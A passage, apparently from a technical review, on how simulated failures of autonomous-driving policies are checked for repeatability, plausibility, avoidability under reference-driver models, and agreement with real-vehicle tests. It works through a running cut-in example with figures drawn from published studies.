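Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 merges, and the other driver never brakes hard straight afterwards. A model that gives this behaviour a probability of one in 100,000 fits the data about as well as one that gives it one in 10 million. Which probability a model gives depends on its mathematical form, such as the normal distribution over STRIVE's hidden variables. The lower probability raises −log q by 4.6, which is more than the difference between the two gentle collisions in the cut-in example. The search can therefore rank failures by probabilities that the recordings don't support.

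The weight of 0.005 in STRIVE is a practical sign of the same problem. Under the full penalty, the traffic model almost ruled out collisions, even though people do crash. Nearly removing the penalty let the adversary reach a collision, but the model then did little to distinguish plausible mistakes from implausible ones. Raising w makes the traffic safer but doesn't necessarily make the crashes more realistic.

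Drivers who crash may also behave in a fundamentally different way from drivers in ordinary traffic. Someone looking at a phone fails to brake at all, rather than braking a little later than usual. Fitting a model to attentive drivers provides no basis for assigning this failure a higher probability than any other strange movement.

### Learning from crash data

One reply is to fit part of the model to crashes. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, argue that records of human crashes keep accumulating even though crashes of automated cars remain rare. They treat traffic as a mixture of two kinds of driving,

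p = (1 − γ)·p_normal + γ·p_risk,

where γ is 0 or 1 at each moment.

A prediction network trained on ordinary driving supplies p_normal. There are too few crashes to train a second network of that size, so Lu and colleagues train a small variational autoencoder on crash data alone. Its input is seven numbers that give two vehicles' relative position, heading and speed, and the speed of each. The input does not include the map or the rest of the traffic.

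The simulation runs on the ordinary predictor until a check on the scene finds a risk factor. γ then switches to 1, and the search adjusts the predictor's parameters so that the vehicles' next states, as represented by the autoencoder's hidden variables, move towards a chosen type of crash. Because the search modifies a network already trained on normal driving, the other car can move gradually from ordinary driving into a dangerous state. The run ends if the vehicles collide. Lu and colleagues report more varied scenarios than existing methods produced.

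KG-ASG makes less use of crash data. Its language model learns from official crash categories, which influence the type of collision and the choice of adversary, but a predictor trained on ordinary traffic still generates the paths. The categories direct the search towards types of crash that really occur, but they do not make the final seconds before impact any more reliable.

Crash data make p_risk more credible, but they do not give its frequency. In Lu and colleagues' model, γ depends on a check for risk factors, not on how often people start to drive dangerously. Crash records also leave out near misses. If a driver cuts in 10 metres ahead and brakes, the event is recorded only if the driver behind fails to stop. A model trained on those records can reproduce how such a crash unfolds, but estimating how many similar cut-ins end harmlessly also requires data on ordinary traffic.

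## Deciding which failures count against the policy

A search may return hundreds of counterexamples, and some of them reveal little about the driving policy. The simulator may have misbehaved, the other driver may have moved in a way no car can, or nobody could have stopped in time. Before handing a failure to the engineers, a tester can put it through five checks:

1. Does the same test fail again?
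2. Could a real road user have behaved like that, and is it plausible that one would?
3. Could a competent driver have avoided the collision?
4. Whose actions created the danger?
5. Is the failure different from those already found?

The repeatability check comes first because the later checks compare one run with another, and the comparison means little if either run would come out differently if repeated.

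### Runs that do not repeat

A test is flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others although nothing in it has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran random tests ten times each on five combinations of simulator and driving system. They used 100 tests for TransFuser, which was slow to run, and 1,000 for each of the others. The table shows the share of tests whose verdict changed between runs.

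| Driving system | Simulator | Staying in lane | Distance from other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in controller | CARLA | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Pylot (modular, with neural networks) | CARLA | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| TransFuser (end-to-end) | CARLA | 40% | 4% |
| BeamNG.AI | BeamNG | 66.9% | 74.4% |
| BeamNG.AI, empty single-lane road | BeamNG | 0.9% | not tested |

The last two rows use the same driver and simulator, but the verdict almost never changed in the test with no traffic and only a road to follow. The high rate in BeamNG therefore depends on the test as well as the software.

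In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) repeated 128 scenarios ten times with TransFuser++, a later version of TransFuser. In CARLA, the number of violations varied between runs in 31.3% of the scenarios. At one four-way stop, the ego vehicle sometimes crossed safely, sometimes hit a red car, and sometimes got stuck facing it. The lighter simulator MetaDrive produced no variation.

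Discarding every flaky failure would lose real ones. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests from the two CARLA systems at the top of the table. The simulation broke the laws of physics in only one, when the streets disappeared from under the car. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for instance by spinning round. In the other 28, the runs differed slightly but all looked like normal driving.

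One passing rerun is not enough to dismiss a failure. If a test crashes in 30% of runs, a single rerun has a 70% chance of passing, while ten reruns have a 3% chance of all passing. Repeating each test can also reveal more violations. In 1,000 random tests of Pylot, Amini and colleagues found 19 violations of the distance requirement with one run per test and 66 when they took the worst of ten runs, which required ten times as much simulation.

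### Chance in the traffic and errors in the simulator

Some variation between runs is deliberate. A traffic model may draw each driver's next movement at random because real drivers differ, and a crash that happens with only some of those draws is still a valid failure. Other variation comes from rounding, the order in which parallel computations finish, or bugs. Osikowicz and colleagues call these two kinds intentional and unintentional nondeterminism, and note that fixing the random seeds controls only the intentional kind.

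A tester can separate variation caused by the simulator from variation caused by the traffic model in two steps. The first is to fix every seed, including any in the policy, and repeat the run. Any remaining variation comes from the simulator or the software around it. The second is to change only the traffic model's seed. Suppose a cut-in scenario ends in a crash in all ten runs with fixed seeds, but in only 12 of 100 runs with new traffic seeds. The simulator is then repeatable, and the policy fails against about 12% of the responses that the traffic model generates. If only six of the ten fixed-seed runs ended in a crash, the simulator itself would be affecting the result.

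Reactive traffic can magnify a tiny simulator error, such as a rounding difference, enough to change the verdict. To detect this, the tester can repeat the run with the other cars following their recorded paths. If the verdict no longer changes, the traffic's responses were magnifying the error.

A repeatable result can still be wrong. *ICSFuzz* (2024) reports that collision detectors in driving simulators sometimes miss collisions, so a tester should also check the recorded positions for overlapping vehicles. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* treats a failure as more reliable when two simulators agree on it. But both can be wrong in the same way if they simplify the same thing, such as tyre grip, and a disagreement does not show which simulator is right.

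### Possible and plausible behaviour

Physical limits are the simplest test of the other road user's behaviour. A program can reject any run in which a car jumps between positions, passes through another vehicle or brakes harder than its tyres allow. It should apply the same limits to the ego vehicle. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, warn of "false rejection", in which the tester wrongly fails the policy because the test demands more braking or acceleration than the vehicle can produce.

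Plausibility is harder to judge. Suppose the other car in the cut-in merges, holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. One of the driver models in UN Regulation 157, discussed below, treats 4 as the limit of comfortable braking, so the manoeuvre is well within what drivers do. A queue ahead would explain the braking, but on an empty road it may result from a fault in the traffic model. A likelihood score from a second traffic model, trained separately from the one in the search, can help find such faults, although both models will be unreliable where their training data contain few crashes.

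When a failure depends on a simulated road user doing something possible but unexplained, it is better to set the failure aside than to delete it, because people sometimes brake for no visible reason. Li and colleagues exclude drivers who break traffic rules from what they call nominal conditions. A tester who applied that restriction everywhere would never find out how the policy responds to someone running a red light.

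### Could a competent driver have avoided it?

An avoidable collision is one that a stated reference driver would have prevented from the same situation. Suppose the reference driver in the cut-in brakes at 8 metres per second squared, half a second after the merge. The closing speed is 7 metres per second, so the gap first shrinks by 3.5 metres. Then both cars brake, the ego vehicle at 8 and the other at 4, and the closing speed falls by 4 metres per second every second. The gap shrinks by a further

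7² / (2 × 4) = 6.1 metres,

which makes 9.6 metres in all. The reference driver therefore avoids contact at any starting gap above 9.6 metres, while the policy needs 27.6. A crash at 15 metres counts against the policy, and a crash at 8 metres does not.

The crash at 8 metres may still matter because the policy hits the other car at 8.9 metres per second, while the reference driver would have hit it at 3.6. A tester who records only whether a collision was avoidable would miss that difference.

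The 9.6 metres depends entirely on the two numbers chosen for the reference driver, and there are several competing ways to choose a standard.

### Rerunning with a changed policy

In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) call a collision avoidable if the same system, with different settings, avoids it in the same scenario, so they need no model of a human driver. They tested an industrial partner's path planner, whose settings were the weights it gave to risks such as harsh acceleration.

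One study compared two ways of searching for avoidable collisions. The first looked for a collision and then for settings that prevented it. The second looked for both at once and found more avoidable collisions, sometimes where the two-stage search found none. The two-stage search tended to pick collisions so severe that no settings could prevent them.

In the cut-in, the verdict depends on which settings the tester may change.

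| Starting gap (m) | React after 0.5 s, brake at 6 | React after 1 s, brake at 8 | React after 0.5 s, brake at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | avoids | avoids | avoids |
| 17 | avoids | crashes | avoids |
| 15 | crashes | crashes | avoids |
| 8 | crashes | crashes | crashes |

If only one setting is adjustable, the crash at 15 metres counts as "unavoidable", even though a better policy would have prevented it. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) object in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* that the definition assumes a sound system with poor settings, when the planning logic or the perception may itself be faulty. The definition is also tied to one planner's design, and a learned policy usually has no such settings to adjust. A tester could substitute another trained version of the policy, but a failure that both versions share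 would then look unavoidable.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

RSS gives each road user a duty once a situation becomes dangerous, and assigns responsibility to whoever fails to carry it out. In the version that Corso and colleagues used to reward blameworthy collisions, two cars are in danger when they are too close both along the road and across it. The duty depends on which distance became too small last. If it was the distance along the road, the car behind must brake. If it was the sideways distance, both cars must stop moving sideways towards each other.

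In the cut-in, the cars were already within the RSS distance of 50.1 metres while they were in separate lanes, so the ɱerge made the situation dangerous. The ego vehicle is moving straight ahead, which is all these rules require of it here, so it would be blameless at 15 metres even if it never braked.

If the braking duty is applied instead, whether the crash counts against the policy depends on the assumed response time. With the response time of 1 second and the braking of 6 metres per second squared used earlier, the policy meets that duty and still crashes. With the response time of zero that Corso and colleagues chose for their simulated car, the policy's one-second delay would be improper. They used only a subset of the RSS rules, and they warn that the parameters affect which failures a search finds.

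RSS works better for the fourth check than for the third, because it identifies who broke a rule, and a driver who broke none may still have been able to prevent the crash.

### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers the approval of automated lane-keeping systems. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, says the regulation provides two driver models to separate preventable from unpreventable traffic situations. According to Lexploria's copy of the text, the regulation's specific rule for cut-ins applies only if the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Situations outside the specific rules fall under a general clause, which requires the system to reduce risk at least as well as could "a competent and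 careful human driver".

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how both models work. Neither can steer. The careful-driver model begins to perceive a cut-in when the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds before it can brake. It then brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and reaches its full deceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared after a further 0.6 seconds. The Fuzzy Safety Model brakes in proportion to the risk, at up to 6 metres per second squared.

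In the cut-in at 15 metres, whether the careful-driver model crashes depends on when it first perceives the other car's sideways movement. If it perceives the movement only as the car enters the lane, it brakes 1.15 seconds later and crashes. Perceiving the movement 0.72 seconds earlier lets it start braking 0.43 seconds after the car enters the lane and stay 1.2 metres clear. If a scenario file made the other car change lane instantly, the model would have no earlier movement to perceive, so it would crash and the policy's failure would be excused.

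Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real cut-ins in which the driver braked and narrowly avoided a crash. They removed the driver's braking from the recording, let each model take over, and kept the other car on its recorded path. The careful-driver model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cut-ins. The Fuzzy Safety Model braked much earlier than the drivers, and may have been reacting to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the careful-driver model is not as competent as it should be and that the Fuzzy Safety Model is too careful. The three crashes are weaker evidence against the careful-driver model than its late braking, because the sample contains only drivers who avoided a crash, and a fair model of an ordinary careful driver might also crash in a few of those situations.

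Tran and colleagues extended the careful-driver model to oncoming cars that make a U-turn or swerve round an obstacle. They ran the model against each scripted path to label the scenario avoidable or unavoidable. They then tested the open-source driving system Autoware and six end-to-end learned policies in scenarios near the boundary between the two labels. All seven had weaknesses in scenarios labelled avoidable. Since the model can only brake, "unavoidable" means that braking would not have been enough, and a driver who steered might have avoided the collision.

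### Waymo's Reference Driver

Waymo (2026) uses a more elaborate model, the Reference Driver or ReD, which it developed with TU Delft. An earlier Waymo model called NIEON estimated when an attentive human might react. ReD also chooses what to do, by braking, swerving or both. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, set out how it works. At each time step, the model:

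1. estimates the other car's position and speed from how large it looks and how fast it appears to grow;
2. predicts many possible movements for that car, giving more weight to those that follow traffic norms;
3. adds up a measure of surprise, which grows while its current plan leads towards a bad outcome;
4. samples a limited number of new plans once the total passes a threshold, and picks the best.

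Schumann and colleagues' model generates the delay before a driver reacts instead of using a fixed number. When a car ahead braked suddenly, the simulated driver took about 1 second to brake at short following distances and longer when there was more room, as people do. They fitted the model's parameters by hand to two kinds of conflict, then tested it without changes on a third, in which a car turned into the simulated driver's path at an intersection.

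ReD also reproduces human failures. When an oncoming car drifted straight towards the driver at a medium angle, most people in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. Letting it evaluate ten times as many plans reduced its crash rate to 51.6%. Testers would excuse many of those crashes if they wanted a human benchmark, but not if they wanted to know what a computer could have done.

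ReD samples at random, so its result is the share of runs in which it avoids the collision, and someone must decide how large that share must be for the collision to count as avoidable. In the cut-in at 15 metres, a driver who reacts after 1 second cannot avoid contact by braking, even at 8 metres per second squared. ReD would probably have to swerve, so the result would also depend on whether the next lane was free.

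### When the policy created the emergency

The crash at 8 metres looks less excusable if the other car had been signalling for 2 seconds before it merged. When the signalling began, that car was 22 metres ahead, and the policy kept driving at 25 metres per second. A driver who slowed at 2 metres per second squared would have reached the merge at 21 metres per second with a gap of 12 metres. Even with the policy's slow reaction, that would have left 2.3 metres to spare. A reference driver who takes over at the merge cannot reveal the policy's error, because it happened before then.

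| Standard | Does the crash at 15 m count? | Does the crash at 8 m count, after the ignored signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference driver (0.5 s, 8 m/s²) from the merge | Yes | No |
| Changed settings | Only if both delay and braking can change | Yes, if some setting makes the policy ease off |
| RSS, as Corso and colleagues applied it | No | No |
| Careful-driver model | Yes, if the drift was visible 0.72 s earlier | No, with the same warning |
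| ReD | Probably only if it can swerve | Only if it starts before the merge and eases off |

Waymo says that ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and stays out of a conflict, which this case requires. The three conflicts in the published evaluation all tested reactions to another driver's sudden move, so they provide little evidence of how well ReD models anticipation. The model also predicts that other cars will stay in their lanes until it has evidence otherwise, and the tester's programming of the norms determines whether an indicator counts as evidence. In *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues restrict that testing method to conflicts that other road users initiate, so a developer needs other tests for emergencies that the policy causes.

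A tester can look for such errors by handing control to the reference driver at earlier and earlier moments. If the reference driver can't avoid the crash when it takes over at the merge but can when it takes over 2 seconds earlier, the tester should examine what the policy did in those 2 seconds. The takeover must not be too early, because almost any crash is avoidable if the reference driver can slow down a minute beforehand, and a policy judged by that standard would have to drive very slowly.

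### Reference drivers in reactive traffic

Olleja, Tran, Schumann and their colleagues all keep the other vehicle on a fixed path while the reference driver responds. This keeps the comparison clean, but it has the same weakness as log replay. Suppose the policy slows down, the other driver takes this as an invitation to merge, and the policy then speeds up again. If the other vehicle's path is fixed, the reference driver faces the same merge, even though it would never have invited it.

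If the traffic can react to the reference driver, the result is ambiguous in the same way as when an old counterexample is rerun on a retrained policy. The other driver may now stay in lane, in which case the reference driver avoids the collision without having to do anything.

The tester learns more by running both versions. The comparison with a fixed path from the merge onward isolates the reaction to the emergency. The comparison with reactive traffic from several seconds earlier covers the whole encounter, and the tester should repeat it with many traffic seeds for both the policy and the reference driver. If dangerous merges happen in 12% of the policy's runs and 2% of the reference driver's, the policy is probably provoking them. If the rates are about equal, the conflict is due more to the traffic than to the policy.

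### Grouping duplicates

The policy crashes at every starting gap below 27.6 metres when the other car brakes, so a search can return hundreds of cut-ins that differ by a few centimetres. Counting them separately would make one weakness look like hundreds. Testers can merge near-copies using a distance between paths, such as the one Corso and colleagues used to encourage variety, but similar paths may have different causes. A policy that fails to detect the other car can leave almost the same track as one that detects it and brakes late.

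Grouping failures by what prevents them is more useful for repair. Reacting sooner prevents the crash at 17 metres, but preventing the one at 15 metres also requires harder braking. A tester cannot adjust reaction time and braking force separately in a learned policy, but can let the reference driver take over only the braking or only the steering, or have the simulator give the policy the true positions of other cars. If the policy avoids the crash when given the true positions, the fault is probably in perception.

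A policy that fails in two similar scenarios may still pass some of the scenarios between them. Li and colleagues tested whether eight open driving systems had two properties. The first was that passing a hard test implies passing easier ones, and the second was that passing a manoeuvre from its start implies passing it from any point along the way. Most of the eight lacked these properties. A learned policy might crash at 12 and 20 metres but brake in time at 16, in which case the two crashes may have separate causes. A few runs at distances between two crashes will show whether to group them.

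### Reducing a failure to its cause

A counterexample may contain a dozen cars, rain and eight seconds of other drivers' actions, most of which had nothing to do with the crash. Arcaini, Ishikawa and Zhang (2022) reduce a driving scenario to the smallest one that shows the same failure. Delta debugging is a general method for this. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts it to simulations that do not repeat exactly. The basic algorithm splits the input into parts and tests each part alone, then the input with each part removed. Whenever a smaller version still fails, the algorithm continues from there. If none does, it splits the input more finely. It stops when removing any single element makes the failure disappear.

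In the cut-in at 15 metres, suppose the other car brakes at 4 metres per second squared for three half-second steps, and the cars collide at 7.1 metres per second. Without the third step, they still collide, at 5 metres per second. They miss by 0.75 metres with only the first step and by 1.75 metres with only the second, so the reduced cause is the first two steps, or one second of braking. The tester has to decide beforehand whether a slower impact counts as the same failure.

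When a test's outcome varies between runs, one passing run after part of the test is removed does not prove that the part was necessary for the failure. Valle and colleagues therefore repeat the runs and compare the failures statistically. To save time, they do the full comparison only when needed. They tested this method on a lift-dispatching system and a small mobile robot, but not on cars in traffic. The reduced tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, apparently because the removed parts had been adding irrelevant variation.

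Reactive traffic makes it harder to reduce a failing scenario to the vehicles it needs, because removing one vehicle changes what the others do. If the merging car braked for a lorry ahead, deleting the lorry also deletes the braking, and the crash disappears even though the lorry never came near the ego vehicle. If the remaining vehicles follow their recorded paths instead, the crash still happens, which shows that the merging car's braking is enough to make the policy fail. Letting them react shows that the lorry caused the braking. An engineer needs the recorded-path result to repair the policy, and a tester needs the reactive result to judge whether the situation is plausible.

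## Checking simulated failures against real vehicles

A failure may happen only in the simulator even if it repeats on every run, is judged avoidable and can be reduced to one second of another driver's braking. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) name two errors it can cause. A false alarm is a simulated failure that would not occur on the road, while false confidence occurs when the policy passes in simulation but would fail in reality.

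The cut-in can produce both missed collisions and false alarms. When the other car holds its speed, the simulated policy needs a starting gap of 11.1 metres to avoid a collision. If the real brakes take 0.3 seconds to build up pressure and the simulator leaves this out, the gap shrinks by another 2.1 metres, so the real car needs 13.2 metres. A cut-in at 12 metres then passes in simulation but ends in a collision on the road. If instead the brakes are accurate but a poor camera image adds 0.3 seconds to the policy's reaction time in simulation, the real car needs only 9 metres, and a simulated collision at 10 metres is a false alarm.

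### Why a search finds the simulator's faults

Suppose a bug makes any car that merges between 30 and 31 metres ahead vanish from the simulated lidar. The policy never brakes, and the robustness falls to about −25 metres over eight seconds. The worst genuine failure, at a gap of 5 metres, has a robustness of −6.1 metres. If the tester samples gaps at random between 5 and 40 metres, about one failure in seven is a false alarm. A guided search that finds the bug will rank the false alarm ahead of every genuine failure because its robustness is lowest, and an evolutionary search may fill its population with copies of it.

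More searching does not reduce false confidence, because it cannot find failures that the simulator never produces. To find those, the tester has to repeat some of the passing runs on a real car.

Experiments with a model car suggest that optimisation favours false alarms. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16-scale car with its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its track. Three neural networks steered from camera images on an 11-metre track with no traffic. The researchers disturbed the images with ready-made corruptions, such as blur and fog, and with a pattern optimised to push the steering to one side.

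| Disturbance | Pairs of runs | Equally severe | Worse in simulation | Worse on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made corruptions | 285 | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| Optimised pattern | 36 | 56% | 44% | 0% |

The ready-made corruptions caused false confidence more often than false alarms, while the optimised pattern never had a worse effect on the real car than in simulation. Stocco and colleagues think simulated images are easier to attack because their pixel values are more predictable. However, they trained separate networks for the simulated and real cars, so training may explain some of the differences. Attacks on camera images are also only an indirect guide to the results of a search over traffic.

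### A pedestrian crossing on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested simulated failures on a track in California with a full-size car. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system that uses neural networks to detect obstacles. It turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated, then walked on. The scenario had three parameters: when the pedestrian started walking, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian, so the robustness was the smallest distance between them minus 2.5 metres.

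About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose two of these to run on the track, along with three safe cases that were close to unsafe ones and two that were surrounded by other safe cases. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Case | Simulated robustness (m) | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Robustness on the track (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
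| Unsafe 1 | −0.27 | 4 | 2 | −0.44 to 3.69 |
| Unsafe 2 | −0.59 | 4 | 3 | −0.92 to 0.74 |
| Marginal 1 | 1.55 | 2 | 0 | 4.70 to 5.39 |
| Marginal 2 | 2.28 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 to 11.88 |
| Marginal 3 | 3.35 | 3 | 1 | −0.56 to 3.86 |
| Safe 1 | 2.95 | 3 | 0 | 0.29 to 6.00 |
| Safe 2 | 3.45 | 2 | 0 | 3.86 to 6.50 |

Five of the eight runs of unsafe cases were unsafe again (62.5%), and the car hit the dummy in one of those five. Fourteen of the 15 runs of safe cases stayed safe (93.3%). The eight unsafe-case runs came from only two cases, and even if they were independent, five recurrences would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 91%.

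The 93.3% could also leave many real failures undetected, because simulated passes vastly outnumber simulated failures. If one in 15 of the simulated passes failed in reality, the 1,294 cases would include about 85 real failures that the simulator had missed and only about 16 that it had found. The true number of missed failures is probably lower, since ten of the 15 track runs of simulated passes came from marginal cases. But the simulated margin did not reliably predict which cases would fail. The marginal case that failed had a larger simulated margin than one of the two cases labelled safe.

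Fremont and colleagues sampled their cases at random, so the recurrence rate might be lower for failures found by a guided search. They also left out some unsafe cases in which the pedestrian started late, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

### Why the track runs differed

Fremont and colleagues list several possible causes of the differences between the simulated and real runs. GPS error could move the car's starting point, the simulated lidar returned fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers in the car and the simulator. The platform could not start the dummy automatically, so an operator started it by hand when a timer ran out. A small timing error can change a test's result. In the cut-in, a robot car that merged 0.2 seconds late would shorten a 12-metre gap to 10.6 metres and turn a near miss into a collision.

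To remove such errors from the comparison, they measured how the dummy had actually moved in four track runs and re-simulated each run five times with those values. They compared the paths using the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst deviation between two runs and counts a shift of either 1 metre or 1 second as 1. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on average, and repeated simulations differed from one another by 1 to 4. A simulated safety margin guarantees a safe real run only if it is larger than the deviation, and the largest margin in the table is 3.45 metres.

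The recorded data also suggested why each unsafe track run had failed. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo had not detected the pedestrian for at least a second before impact. In another run of the same case, it kept switching between giving way and going first. In a third unsafe run, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Two runs of one test can therefore fail for different reasons, and a tester who compares only the verdicts may mistake a new fault for confirmation of the simulated one.

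### Perception or vehicle motion

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) used a small indoor car to find out which parts of a simulation cause the errors. It tested an end-to-end policy that drove from camera images and a modular system that used lidar. Each drove in full simulation, on the real car with simulated sensor data, and on the real car in mixed reality, which adds virtual obstacles to real sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track.

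| Test | Driving system | Reality | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | End-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | End-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

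The end-to-end policy failed only in simulation in the first test, and only on the real car in the unfamiliar second room. It had learned from real images of the first room, so the simulated images may have caused its failures there. In the second room, the simulated images probably did not show the change in appearance that caused the real car to fail. Mixed-reality testing produced the same number of failures as the real car in every test.

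Inaccurate vehicle motion mattered less. The simulated car travelled 30% too far for the same throttle and turned left too tightly. But when the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed every run in both simulation and reality, which suggests that perception errors caused its four real-world failures. According to the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the virtual-testing protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, allows idealised perception. That would have hidden all four failures in this experiment. The experiment included only a handful of runs past stationary obstacles, so it did not test interactions with other drivers.

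The policy in the car may also differ from the one in the simulator. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a network can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to run on a vehicle's computer. A tester can avoid some of this difference by running the search on the converted network.

### Agreement between simulators

Repeating a failure in a second simulator takes far less effort than a track test and can remove false alarms that depend on one simulator's faults. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated search-based tests of a driver-assistance system in two industrial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Stocco and colleagues describe the agreement between the results as low. Sorokin and colleagues also found that their fast and slow simulators agreed mainly on safe runs.

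A search can target failures that occur in several simulators. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, an average of 70% of the failures from such a search were valid, meaning that they did not depend on the simulator, compared with 47% from a search in one simulator. The study did not check whether the valid failures would happen on a real car. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that two simulators together predicted the failures of a small car's digital twin better than either did alone. But the twin is also a simulator, so this result does not show how well the two simulators would predict failures of the physical car.

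### Choosing which runs to repeat

Track time is scarce, so a tester can repeat only a few of the simulated failures and an even smaller share of the passes. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up one scenario, then another half-day for around 25 runs.

Stocco and colleagues tested whether the network's uncertainty could help choose which simulated passes to repeat on the real car. They ran the network several times on each image with random parts switched off and measured how much its steering varied. The real car failed 25 of the 86 tests that the simulated car had passed. Repeating only the 42 tests with above-median uncertainty would have found 21 of those failures with about half the physical testing. The method requires access to the network's internals, so an outside tester with a black-box policy could not use it.

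Safety also limits which tests can be run on a real vehicle. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) checked simulations of J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way, against runs with a real car. Because a failed J-turn can end in a rollover, the paper used simulation to choose the conditions with the lowest risk, and the real car reversed at only about 6 metres per second. Comparing the real and simulated runs exposed a defect that neither set had revealed alone. But tests in the safest conditions provide little direct evidence about the severe failures that a search is meant to find.

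### What 235 studies measured

The review by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 peer-reviewed studies of the reality gap in testing automated driving. Of these, 76% try to reduce the gap and the rest only measure it. The review sorts the main measures into four families: sensor output, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measures from more than one family, and only three report all four.

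The largest group of studies (107) covers sensor output or perception, while 34 studies report safety outcomes. Many studies can therefore show that simulated images look more like real ones, but not that the policy crashes in the same situations in simulation and in reality. Image realism and agreement on crashes may be unrelated, since a better image may leave the driving unchanged, while a small timing error can change the test result near a braking threshold. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for paired real and simulated tests that count both the failures that occur only in simulation and those that occur only in reality. The results from the California track allow both to be counted.

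The evidence on other road users is thin, although 50 studies aim to make traffic more realistic, almost as many as the 56 that work on camera perception. Only 15 studies focus on road users' behaviour alone, and another 21 study it together with other parts of the gap between simulation and reality. Among the techniques for reducing this gap, the review found just one human-reactive traffic model.

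Studies that included vehicle motion most often used a real vehicle as the reference. For the 195 studies that included other road users, the most common reference was recorded data, used in 89 of them. Like the realism scores for traffic models, comparisons with recordings do not test how other road users respond to actions the recorded ego vehicle did not take.

### Real cars in responsive traffic

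Testers can surround a real car with virtual vehicles that respond to it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes such a test at Mcity, a test track in Michigan, where a real car running Autoware drove alone. A simulator tracked the car's position and moved virtual cars in response, and the test system added those cars to the real car's camera image. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) explains that a separate competence test used physical robots, but this test involved too many other vehicles to do so.

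This arrangement uses real brakes, tyres and software timing. In the cut-in, it could show whether the car needs 11.1 or 13.2 metres. But a traffic model still controls the other drivers, so the test cannot show whether a person would accelerate, hold their speed or brake after merging. The virtual cars also reflect no light or radar waves, so any sensor signal from them is artificial.

Soft robot targets solve the sensor problem, and the car can hit them without injuring anyone. But the dummy Fremont and colleagues used did not react to the car. They had wanted it to start walking when the car came within a set distance, but the platform did not support this, so the dummy followed a fixed script. A reactive target would need the car's position many times a second and a traffic model to choose each movement. Its responses would be only as realistic as that model, and a dummy cannot glance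 at the car or wave it through.

Human responses have to come from people, so in the cut-in a volunteer could drive the merging car while the automated car followed, and the tester could record what the volunteer did after each merge. The tester would need 59 merges to have a 95% chance of seeing a response that occurs in one merge out of 20. Fremont and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes per run, and at that rate 59 merges would take 10 to 15 hours for a single starting gap. The volunteers would know they were in a test and might be more alert than usual. The tester also could not safely use the short gaps at which the policy is expected to crash.

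Virtual reality removes the danger. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe one study that put a real pedestrian into a mixed-reality test. But people may take more risks when they know the car cannot hit them, and only one of the 235 studies compared how people drive in a virtual scene with how they drive in a real vehicle.

Trials with volunteers at safe gaps could show which traffic model responds most like people, and that model could then control the virtual cars around a real one. The tester would still have to assume that the model remains accurate at shorter gaps.

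### Learned sensor simulators

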